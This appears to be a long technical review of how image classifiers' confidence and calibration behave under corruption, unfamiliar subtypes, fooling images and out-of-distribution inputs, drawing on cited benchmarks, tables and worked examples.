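The five strengths are grades rather than units of measurement. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image networks, leaves out grade 5 because the damage can hide the object altogether. It also found that Gaussian noise visibly hurt CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, from grade 3, while shot noise did so only from grade 4. Comparing grades therefore makes most sense within a single type of corruption.

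### Calibration worsens as severity rises

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, using 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell and ECE rose as the corruption became more severe. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits by increasing amounts. In these tests, several methods of estimating confidence lost accuracy at similar rates, but the quality of their probabilities differed much more.

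Ovadia and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on clean images. It kept ECE low when the damage was mild, but ECE rose considerably at the higher grades. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks gave the lowest ECE under heavy damage, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary one, so the benefit of averaging did not come simply from size.

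In *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-100-C. Its ECE on clean images was 10.8 points, the worst of the five networks they tested on that dataset. By grade 5, its ECE had tripled.

| Grade | ECE, average of 15 corruptions | Brightness | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Glass blur |
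|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 31.0 |
| 3 | 22.6 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 48.8 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 51.7 | 43.0 |
| 5 | 33.0 | 17.0 | 49.7 | 55.5 | 39.8 |

Average ECE rises by 3 to 6 points per grade, but it rises this steadily for few of the individual corruptions. With brightness, ECE hardly changes until grade 5, while with contrast it more than doubles between grades 4 and 5. With glass blur, it falls at grade 3, jumps at grade 4 and then falls again.

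ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. On the worst noise, though, the network is almost certainly overconfident, because underconfidence of 55 points would require it to be right on more than 55% of the noisiest images while reporting almost no confidence. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images reduced the average ECE at grade 5 only from 33.0 to 29.3. Chakraborty and colleagues' new recalibration method reduced it to 9.9.

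### Scores fall, but some wrong answers still pass

A rising ECE could mean that confidence doesn't respond to damage at all, or that it responds too weakly. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) has figures that help distinguish the two. It studies conformal prediction, a method that returns a list of possible labels instead of a single one. A label is listed only if its score passes a threshold, which in this paper was set using clean images. If no label passes, the list is empty and the system in effect gives no answer.

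| Corruption and grade | Empty lists | Lists containing the right label | Right label present, among non-empty lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 6.3% | 84.1% | 90% |
| Brightness, 5 | 10.3% | 74.6% | 83% |
| Contrast, 3 | 17.1% | 60.0% | 72% |
| Contrast, 5 | 75.7% | 5.3% | 22% |
| Defocus blur, 3 | 26.8% | 50.0% | 68% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For contrast at grade 5, 24.3% of lists were not empty, and 5.3 / 24.3 is about 22%. The scores clearly responded to the damage, since three-quarters of these images had no label above the threshold. But nearly four in five of the non-empty lists did not include the right label. A threshold that works on clean images can therefore stop most of the bad answers on damaged ones, while most of the answers that still pass are wrong.

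Losing the ability to separate classes and losing calibration are also partly separate problems. *CRS-Bench* (2026) measured both for medical-image networks under corruption and found a correlation of 0.63 across 43 comparisons, so one loss accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. On photographs of skin lesions, two networks, MedGemma and MedSigLIP, still separated the classes well even though their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 11 and 9 points, respectively. On chest X-rays, ECE never rose by more than 4 points. A hospital that checked only whether a network still separated the classes would miss the loss of calibration on skin lesions.

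### Unfamiliar members of a familiar category

Conditions can also get worse while every picture looks normal, with no noise or fog. If a classifier is trained to recognise birds, its input will eventually include species that were not in its training set. "Bird" is still the right answer for these pictures, so they do not fall outside every known category.

Su and colleagues, who reported the drop in ResNet-50's accuracy mentioned in the discussion of fog, set up this situation on five datasets. The largest, ImageNet-25, has 25 broad categories, such as dog, fungus and footwear. Each contains narrower subtypes, such as dog breeds. The researchers trained classifiers on images of 383 subtypes, labeled only by broad category. They set aside other images of the same subtypes, some for choosing and recalibrating the classifiers and some for testing. A second test set contained only images of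 the 3,872 subtypes left out of training.

They trained five architectures from scratch: AlexNet, two sizes of ResNet, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network. Their results for ImageNet-25 were:

| Network | Accuracy, familiar subtypes | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.7% | 51.3% | 82.8% | 72.7% |
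| ResNet-18 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 92.6% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.1% | 50.1% | 92.5% | 83.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 91.3% | 61.3% | 95.4% | 86.7% |

In all five models, accuracy fell by roughly three times as much as confidence, or more. ResNet-50 lost 30.3 points of accuracy but only 11.2 of confidence, and its ECE rose from 2.5 to 21.7 points. Confidence was no more reliable in newer architectures, since ViT-B/16 had the largest increase in ECE, at 25.4 points.

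Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For ResNet-50, the AUROC for this task fell from 0.93 on familiar subtypes to 0.78 on unfamiliar ones.

The gap was as wide on Living-17 and Nonliving-26, which take both the familiar and the unfamiliar subtypes from the standard ImageNet classes. It therefore probably doesn't come from the choice of pictures in ImageNet-25, where the unfamiliar subtypes come from a larger collection than the familiar ones and some might be harder or badly labelled. On iNaturalist, which groups thousands of species into 25 biological orders, accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points and confidence fell by 2 to 4.

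The variety of training examples seems to matter a lot. ImageNet-25 has 117 familiar subtypes of dog, and ResNet-50's accuracy on unfamiliar dogs was 96.0%, with an ECE of 2.2 points. The dataset has only three familiar subtypes of big cat, and accuracy fell from 96.0% on familiar big cats to 5.3% on unfamiliar ones. The ECE on the unfamiliar ones was 80.6 points, which implies an average confidence of about 86%. The model may have labelled some of them "cat", which is a separate category in the dataset. To test the effect of variety directly, Su and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on one to four subtypes per category while keeping the number of images constant. Going from one subtype to four reduced the increase in ECE from 30.6 to 22.6 points.

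### The same loss of accuracy, caused by visible damage

Corruption also makes classifiers overconfident, so these results don't yet show that unfamiliar subtypes are a special problem. A fair comparison needs two changes that reduce accuracy by the same amount. Su and colleagues therefore applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at all five severity grades, to their test images of familiar subtypes. For each corruption, they then estimated the severity at which accuracy would fall as much as it did with the unfamiliar subtypes.

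Suppose the unfamiliar subtypes lower accuracy by 30 points, while blur lowers it by 20 points at grade 2 and 40 at grade 3. The matching severity is halfway between those grades. If blur lowers confidence by 12 points at grade 2 and 24 at grade 3, its matched confidence loss is 18 points. The researchers averaged these losses over every corruption that could be matched. They left out any corruption whose accuracy loss was already larger than the subtypes' at grade 1 or still smaller at grade 5.

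| Dataset | Accuracy lost | Corruptions matched | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unfamiliar subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | about 30 | 14 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 | about 32 | 11 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | about 39 | 11 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist | about 13 | 3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | | | 17.3 | 9.9 |

On all four datasets, confidence responded more to visible damage than to unfamiliar members of a known category. Even if confidence drops sensibly in fog, it may not drop as much when new species or new products appear. Confidence fell too little even under visible damage. On ImageNet-25, it fell 18.6 points while accuracy fell about 30.

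Su and colleagues ran the corruption tests only on ResNet-50, so the contrast between damaged and unfamiliar inputs might be smaller or larger in other architectures. The iNaturalist row depends on just three corruptions. The corruption figures are averages, and the CIFAR-100-C results suggest that individual corruptions can differ widely.

Pretraining narrowed the contrast between unfamiliar subtypes and corruption. The researchers took a ResNet-50 pretrained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, froze it, and trained only a final layer to predict the 25 broad categories. On unfamiliar subtypes, it lost 28.0 points of accuracy and 14.5 of confidence, and ECE rose by 12.8 points, compared with 19.2 without pretraining. For each point of accuracy lost, confidence fell by 0.52 points with unfamiliar subtypes and 0.56 with corruption, compared with 0.37 and 0.76 without pretraining. The 0.76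 figure doesn't quite fit the matched comparison, where confidence fell 18.6 points for a 30-point loss of accuracy, or about 0.62 per point, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from a weaker response to corruption. Either way, the strong contrast was found in networks trained from scratch on broad labels, whereas many practical classifiers start from a pretrained network.

### Could recalibration or a detector catch the unfamiliar subtypes?

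Su and colleagues also tried the usual remedies, such as temperature scaling. They fitted it on familiar subtypes, where it reduced ResNet-50's ECE to 1.4 points for both ImageNet-25 and iNaturalist. On unfamiliar subtypes, ECE fell from 21.7 to 17.8 points for ImageNet-25 and from 19.3 to 8.3 for iNaturalist. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, did slightly better than temperature scaling on unfamiliar subtypes in ImageNet-25 but worse on the other three datasets.

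When the researchers fitted the temperature to the unfamiliar images, they got a much higher value, which reduced ECE on those images to between 2 and 5 points. But the fit used labels that nobody would have in practice. The higher temperature also made the classifier underconfident on familiar subtypes, where ECE rose to about 10 points, and left the ranking of answers as poor as before. Using a separate temperature for each group would require knowing which images were unfamiliar.

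The researchers therefore tested three scores as detectors of unfamiliar subtypes: confidence; the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number; and the distance between an image's representation and the average representation of the nearest category. On ImageNet-25 their AUROCs were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.45, the last slightly worse than guessing. A confidence threshold that falsely flagged 5% of familiar images caught 12% to 16% of unfamiliar ones on the three ImageNet-based datasets, and 6% on iNaturalist.

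The distance score probably fails because of the training labels. Training a network to label every breed "dog" doesn't reward it for separating breeds, so its representations of familiar and unfamiliar breeds end up in the same region. The distance score's AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.75 with the pretrained ResNet-50, which had learned narrower classes.

### Turning up the snow

Image-processing programs can blur a photograph, but they can't convincingly bury a car in snow. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce such changes gradually. They trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights for each combination of category and change, such as "car" and "heavy snow". The generator then runs with the weights

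θ* = θ + s × θ_snow

where θ stands for the original weights, θ_snow for the adjustments, and s for the scale. With s = 0 the picture is unchanged, and raising s adds snow. The generator builds a picture in many steps, and the researchers switched the adjustments on only after the first quarter of them. By then the layout is mostly settled, so the same car stays in roughly the same place.

The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet categories and 14 changes. Six are weather or air conditions, such as fog and sandstorms, and eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. Strong changes can destroy the object, so Dünkel and colleagues filtered out pictures that no longer seemed to show the right category. In a check by human viewers, about 1% of the remaining pictures were still wrong. They then tested more than 40 classifiers on about 192,000 images, with no change and at five severities of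 change.

For each picture they recorded the failure point, which is the smallest scale at which the classifier gives a wrong answer:

failure point = min { s : f(x(s)) ≠ c }

Here x(s) is the picture at scale s, f gives the classifier's label, and c is the correct category. Because only a few scales were tested, the true failure point may lie anywhere between the recorded scale and the next lower one tested. Under this definition, a classifier keeps the same failure point even if it recovers at a higher scale.

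Under snow, failures accumulated gradually because different pictures failed at different scales. In cartoon style, most pictures failed near a scale of 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have switched to "comic book", which is an ImageNet category. If this explanation is right, the answer is partly justified, because a cartoon car does look like something from a comic book. The sudden loss of accuracy would then come partly from ImageNet's list of categories and would be weaker evidence of how well the classifier recognises cars.

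How failures increase depends on the classifier as well as the type of change. As a painting effect grew stronger, the transformer DeiT3's failures increased gradually, while ConvNeXt's rose sharply at a scale of 1.5. An older vision transformer did better than the other models when the effect was mild and worse when it was strong. Someone who compares classifiers at only one severity could therefore pick the wrong one for conditions that vary.

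*CNS-Bench* measures accuracy, not confidence. A cluster of failure points shows that many predicted labels changed within the same range of scales, but confidence could have been low throughout that range, or it could have dipped briefly and recovered as the prediction changed to "comic book".

### Why smooth averages can hide jumps

The classifier's answer for a single picture is either right or wrong, so its accuracy on that picture can only change all at once. Across a large test set, accuracy falls smoothly under snow because the classifier fails on different pictures at different scales, but it drops sharply in cartoon style because the classifier fails on many pictures at about the same scale.

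Average confidence can hide sudden drops in the same way, as with the 100 signs whose confidence dropped at different thicknesses of fog. The table below compares three invented groups of five pictures. In group A, each picture's confidence drops suddenly from 0.95 to 0.35, each at a different severity. In group B, all five decline together at a steady rate. In group C, all five drop suddenly at severity 3.

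| Severity | Group A, separate pictures | Average, A | Group B, every picture | Average, B | Average, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | five at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | four at 0.95, one at 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 2 | three at 0.95, two at 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 3 | two at 0.95, three at 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 4 | one at 0.95, four at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
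| 5 | five at 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Groups A and B have identical averages, although no picture in group A ever has a confidence between 0.35 and 0.95. If every picture makes one drop of the same size, the average is

average confidence at s = 0.95 − 0.60 × F(s)

where F(s) is the share of pictures that have already dropped at severity s. The average curve then shows only where the drops occur, and would look just as smooth if every drop were instantaneous.

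Either kind of behaviour could therefore produce the gradual rise in ECE found by Ovadia and colleagues and by Chakraborty and colleagues. Some studies average even more. Rabanser and Papernot, for example, combined all 15 corruptions into one test set for each grade.

A tester has to follow each picture and record its largest one-step change in confidence to tell the groups apart. That change is 0.60 in group A and 0.12 in group B. A histogram of confidences at one severity is not enough, because a cluster of low scores might belong to pictures that were difficult from the start. Five grades are also too coarse to confirm that a change is a jump. Dünkel and colleagues have released adjustments that can produce any scale in between, so they would suit this test.

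The difference matters when setting a confidence threshold. Suppose a system refers a picture to a person whenever confidence is below 0.60. In group A, it refers two pictures at severity 2 and three at severity 3, so the person's workload grows slowly. In group B, it refers none at severity 2 and all five at severity 3, even though confidence fell smoothly for every picture.

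## Why can confidence rise again on inputs unlike anything in training?

When an input changes until it belongs to none of the classes a classifier has learned, as when a handwritten digit gradually becomes noise, confidence should settle near 1/K, where K is the number of classes. If confidence falls and then rises again, nothing in the image justifies the rise. By contrast, when a duck gradually becomes a rabbit, confidence can recover because the image now shows a rabbit. Even in the suspected switch from "car" to "comic book" as an image took on a cartoon style, people could defend the final label.

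Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. That alone doesn't produce high confidence, since four classes with equal logits each get a probability of only 0.25. Confidence is high only when one logit is much larger than the others, so confidence on unfamiliar inputs depends on how those inputs affect the logits.

### The gap between logits can grow without limit

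*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains this for a very common type of network. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two behaviors, the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The units therefore divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.

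Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing scale α. The input then travels along a straight ray away from the origin. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves it can't come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

z_k = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants of that region. The gap between class k and another class l is

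z_k − z_l = α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l)

The last bracket is fixed, while the first term grows in proportion to α. The score of the class with the largest v_k · x therefore rises further and further above the others, and its probability tends to one. The only exceptions are regions where two classes have identical v, and rays on which two classes tie exactly. Hein and colleagues consider identical v very unlikely in a normally trained network, and exact ties affect a negligible share of rays.

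With two classes and a logit gap that grows by 0.5 per unit of scale, confidence is 0.62 at scale 1 and 0.993 at scale 10. Temperature scaling only delays this rise. With the logits divided by 5, confidence still reaches 0.993, but at scale 50.

The theorem describes confidence far along the ray, but confidence can fall before then. In the invented example below, the original class leads its rival by 3 at scale 1, and the lead shrinks by 0.5 per unit of scale. In the second version of the network, a hidden unit switches on at scale 6 and adds 1 per unit of scale to the lead beyond that point.

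| Scale | Lead, no extra unit | Confidence | Lead, with extra unit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 11 | −2 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 16 | −4.5 | 0.99 | 5.5 | 0.996 |

Confidence rises again in both versions. Without the extra unit, the rival class takes over at scale 7 and its confidence rises; with the unit, the original class recovers. In the final region, confidence can stay moderate only if the gap stops changing.

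Other types of classifier behave differently. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training example contributes a bump to the logits that fades with distance d as exp(−γd²). Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε))

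where A is the largest total difference between two classes in the weights of the bumps. With γ = 1, A = 10 and ten classes, being 2.2 units from the nearest example is enough to keep confidence between 0.09 and 0.11. They left it as an open problem to obtain a similar guarantee for neural networks.

### Real images have a largest pixel value

Multiplying an image's pixel values by 10 usually pushes some of them above the maximum, so no camera could record the result. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. To test how much this limit matters, they scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. They then clipped the noise, reducing every value above the maximum to the maximum, and measured confidence again.

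| Network's training images | Median scale for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Almost all the clipped images still received high confidence, although they were valid images with nothing in them. The theorem no longer explains this result, because clipping moves the images off the original ray. At a scale of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with darker specks.

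Noise doesn't always have this effect. On smoothed noise that wasn't enlarged this way, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.83, but the digit network's was only 0.46. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was much more confident on random noise, so the result depends on both the network and the kind of noise.

### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

Researchers can also search for meaningless images that a classifier labels with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this by repeatedly altering images and keeping those that scored highest for some class. AlexNet's median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes reached 88% for images made of regular patterns but only 22% for images resembling television static. Some of the patterns contained a trace of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball",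 but people wouldn't have recognised the object without being told.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later networks, first with about as much searching as the original and then with much more. The table shows median confidence.

| Network | Patterns, original search | Static, original search | Patterns, longer search | Static, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
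| AlexNet | 91% | 26% | 99% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 52% | 29% | 82% | 80% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79% | 95% | 92% | 99.5% |

The vision transformer was the easiest to fool with static, so the problem did not disappear with newer designs. It also occurs where the ReLU theorem does not apply, because a transformer's attention layers are not linear within regions. Gupta and colleagues also found nearly black images, with fewer than 4% of their pixels altered, that all three networks classified with a median confidence above 96%.

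Retraining ResNet-50 with an added "fooling image" class reduced the median confidence that a new search could reach with static from 80% to 3%. But the search still reached 99.95% on the retrained transformer, and the nearly black images still reached 99.7% on the retrained ResNet-50. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) reports the same limitation for CLIP, measured with similarity scores instead of softmax confidence. Retraining lowered the scores for the old fooling image but not for a newly made one.

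These searches show that networks can be highly confident about nonsense images, but not how often a camera would produce such images. Some of the simplest images a faulty camera could produce are plain black, white or grey. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, gave such images to a vision transformer and two versions of ConvNeXt. All three networks rejected every plain image at a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

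Some evidence even suggests that confidence usually falls as inputs become stranger. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. That constant is often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for K equally common classes would be a probability of 1/K for each. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns unlimited scaling and real images stay within a limited range. But it suggests that the endless growth of the logits is not the main cause of high confidence on unfamiliar images.

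### Feature collapse

A more likely cause is that unfamiliar inputs can have final-layer representations that overlap with those of the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports diagnostic experiments and attributes the failures of softmax confidence more to this overlap than to extrapolation.

In the extreme case, known as feature collapse, a network maps different inputs to the same representation. Suppose a classifier has learned to separate apples from bananas by shape alone. A tennis ball would then have the same representation as an apple, even though the two look different. The final layer computes the logits from that representation, so the classifier would assign the ball the same logits, and therefore the same confidence, as the apple.

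Collapse could make confidence rise again without any extreme logits. If an apple gradually turned into an irregular object and then into a tennis ball, its representation might leave the apple region and then return to it. Confidence would fall and then recover, even though the tennis ball belonged to neither class.

Extrapolation and collapse need different remedies. In extrapolation, an input's representation lies far from those of all the training examples. The classifier can still be confident, but a measure of distance would show that the input is unusual. In collapse, the representation coincides with that of a familiar input, so no score computed from it can tell the two inputs apart. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) checks for collapse by estimating how densely the training representations surround each input's representation. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs have no density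 values in common, none of the unfamiliar inputs has collapsed onto a familiar one. Shared values suggest collapse but don't prove it, because different representations can have the same density.

### Training on outliers

The most direct remedy is to train the network on unfamiliar images and penalise its confidence on them. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and added a penalty on the largest class probability for those images. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and applied the penalty there. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

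| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Noise added, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Both versions reduced confidence on noise to 10%, the ideal value for ten classes, without reducing the network's accuracy. They also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which neither had used in training. But they made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of other objects look much like the training set. Noise therefore seems to be a poor substitute for images of unfamiliar animals or vehicles.

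The method doesn't remove the theoretical problem either. The strongest version still reached 99.9% confidence when the researchers enlarged the noise enough, and the median scale needed was 45 instead of 8. After clipping, though, only 3.4% of the images kept a confidence above 95%.

Training with real outlier photographs doesn't clearly solve this. *BootOOD* (2025) compared methods on 200 ImageNet classes. A method trained with outliers had an AUROC of 0.84 for separating familiar images from similar but unfamiliar ones, while ReAct, which only limits unusually large activations in an already trained network, had 0.82. On less similar images, ReAct scored higher, with 0.92 against 0.89.

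### Distance-aware networks and Bayesian last layers

Distance-aware networks are designed to prevent collapse. The best known is SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). The paper's motivating example is a weather chatbot that receives questions on other subjects.

SNGP changes two parts of a network. Spectral normalisation limits the weights of the hidden layers so that distances between representations stay roughly in line with distances between inputs:

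L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

Here h is the representation and d measures the distance between two inputs. The upper limit is a Lipschitz constant, like the one that prevents jumps, and the lower limit prevents collapse. With L₁ = 0.2, two inputs 10 units apart must have representations at least 2 apart. The other change is a Gaussian-process output layer, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples and makes the probabilities more equal. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the output layer is not enough by itself, because it can't detect an input whose representation has collapsed.

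The guarantee is only as good as the measure of distance. If d compares pixels, a striped picture shifted by one pixel counts as very distant from the original. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) notes that, depending on the measure, a distance-aware representation can still discard useful information. Knowing that an input is unusual also doesn't show whether the answer is right. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites extensive experiments in which the density of the representations was not enough to indicate correct answers and gave poor calibration under distribution shift.

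A Bayesian last layer targets the endless growth of the logits instead. Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) identifies this neglected uncertainty as the primary cause of overconfidence far from the data. A Bayesian classifier averages its probabilities over the plausible weights θ, given the training data D:

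p(k | x, D) = ∫ softmax(f_θ(x))_k × p(θ | D) dθ

Suppose the gap between two classes' scores again grows by 0.5 per unit of scale, but this slope is uncertain and follows a bell curve centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. At a very large scale, the leading class gets a probability of almost one under each positive slope and almost zero under each negative slope. About 84% of the slopes are positive, so the average confidence tends to 0.84 instead of one. This limit can still be very close to one, and would be above 0.999999 if the standard deviation were 0.1. Making only the last layer Bayesian also doesn't prevent collapse, because inputs with identical representations still get identical averaged predictions.

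Three large comparisons from 2025 and 2026, described below, include neither SNGP nor Bayesian last layers, so they can't show whether these methods outperform simpler scores on current networks.

### Scores that measure how unfamiliar an input is

The comparisons concentrate on out-of-distribution scores, most of which work with an already trained network. Some use only the logits, as confidence does. Others use the representation, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation h lies from the average μ_c of a class:

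d² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how the training representations spread out, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where they vary little. A newer version, Mahalanobis++, first scales all representations to the same length. Another score, ViM, measures how much of the representation lies outside the main directions of variation and adds this to the softmax as the logit of an extra class, a kind of "none of these".

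These scores are not guaranteed to work in general, and they can fail where plain confidence succeeds. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image when applied to ConvNeXt. A system using them could therefore treat the black image from a covered lens as familiar. With a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance rejected all of these images.

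Bitterwolf and colleagues also found a fault in the standard tests. In a sample from one popular collection of supposedly unfamiliar images, 59.5% contained an object from an ImageNet category, so classifiers were marked wrong for correctly recognising it. To avoid this problem, the team assembled NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs that they checked one by one.

Recent comparisons agree that no score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is best in every setting. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 scores to 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they had been trained. Average detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the standard network's level, and then declined slightly. Some training methods that improve accuracy, such as training on blends of two pictures, also compress the network's representations and make familiar and unfamiliar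 inputs overlap more.

The best score also changes with distance from the training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on small-image datasets. Scores based on probabilities were best at finding ordinary mistakes. For convolutional networks, scores based on raw logits did best on mildly unfamiliar images, and scores based on the geometry of the representation became more competitive as images became less familiar. For vision transformers, the best scores on unfamiliar images were mostly those like ViM, which measure the part of the representation outside its main directions. A monitor that uses a single score might therefore work well on one part of a path and badly on another.

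### What happens when "none of these" has a name?

The hardest unfamiliar images may be ones that people have already mistaken for familiar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 categories. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which the original labellers labelled "electric ray".

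They tested 21 scores on eight networks trained to classify ImageNet, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Even the best combination of score and network accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. A Mahalanobis-type score performed best for six of the eight networks, but it beat the next best by only 2.1 points for ResNet-50 and 2.8 for the largest network. EVA02-L, the most accurate network, accepted 65% of these photographs at best, compared with 17% of those in NINCO. The new collection is deliberately difficult, and more than half of its images show a close relative of the category they were filed under, so these rates don't apply to unfamiliar images in general.

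Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested vision-language models, which compare an image with written category names. This makes it possible to add names for things outside the list. The score is the share of the total that falls on the original names:

s(x) = Σ_known exp(similarity / τ) / (Σ_known exp(similarity / τ) + Σ_added exp(similarity / τ))

where τ is a temperature. If the known names contribute 3 to the total and the added names 9, the score is 0.25.

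Averaged over eight models, the best scoring method without added names accepted 77.8% of the unfamiliar photographs. Adding about 19,600 names of close relatives, generated by a language model, reduced this to 58.6%. Adding the correct names of the objects in the test reduced it to 13.8%. A deployed system wouldn't have the correct names, but since they separated most of these photographs from familiar ones, the models must have represented the two differently and lacked suitable names to choose from.

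### Does confidence reverse along the way?

The comparisons measure how well scores separate collections of different images, so they can't show how often confidence falls and then rises for a single image. Hein and colleagues did scale up individual noise images, but they reported only the scale at which confidence reached 99.9%. Confidence may have dipped first for some of those images, as in the invented example, and risen throughout for others.

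Comparing groups of images at increasing distances from the training data is a partial substitute for changing one image gradually. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset for testing out-of-distribution scores, sorts unfamiliar images into near, far and extreme groups. ViM detected them better with each step from near to extreme. GEN, a score computed from the class probabilities, improved from near to far but did no better on extreme images than on near ones. GEN's results on extreme images varied widely, and the groups contain different pictures, so the comparison can't show how often confidence falls and then rises again as a single image changes. It does suggest that a score based on class probabilities can rate very strange inputs as more familiar than moderately strange ones.

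## What happens inside the network as one category turns into another?

A classifier computes its confidence last, so a sudden change in confidence may have started much earlier. When a generated image gradually changes from a duck to a rabbit, the sudden change could start in the image generator, the classifier's hidden layers or its final layer.

A researcher can find out which by running every image on the path through the network and saving the activations at each step. The distance between the activations for neighbouring images shows how far the representation moved, and the researcher can compare it with the changes in the image and the output. The table below uses invented numbers to show what each explanation would predict for the gap between the duck and rabbit logits, where 1 represents an average step on the same path.

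| Where the sharp change starts | Change in image | Change in representation | Change in logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden layers | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Final layer | 1 | 1 | 5 |

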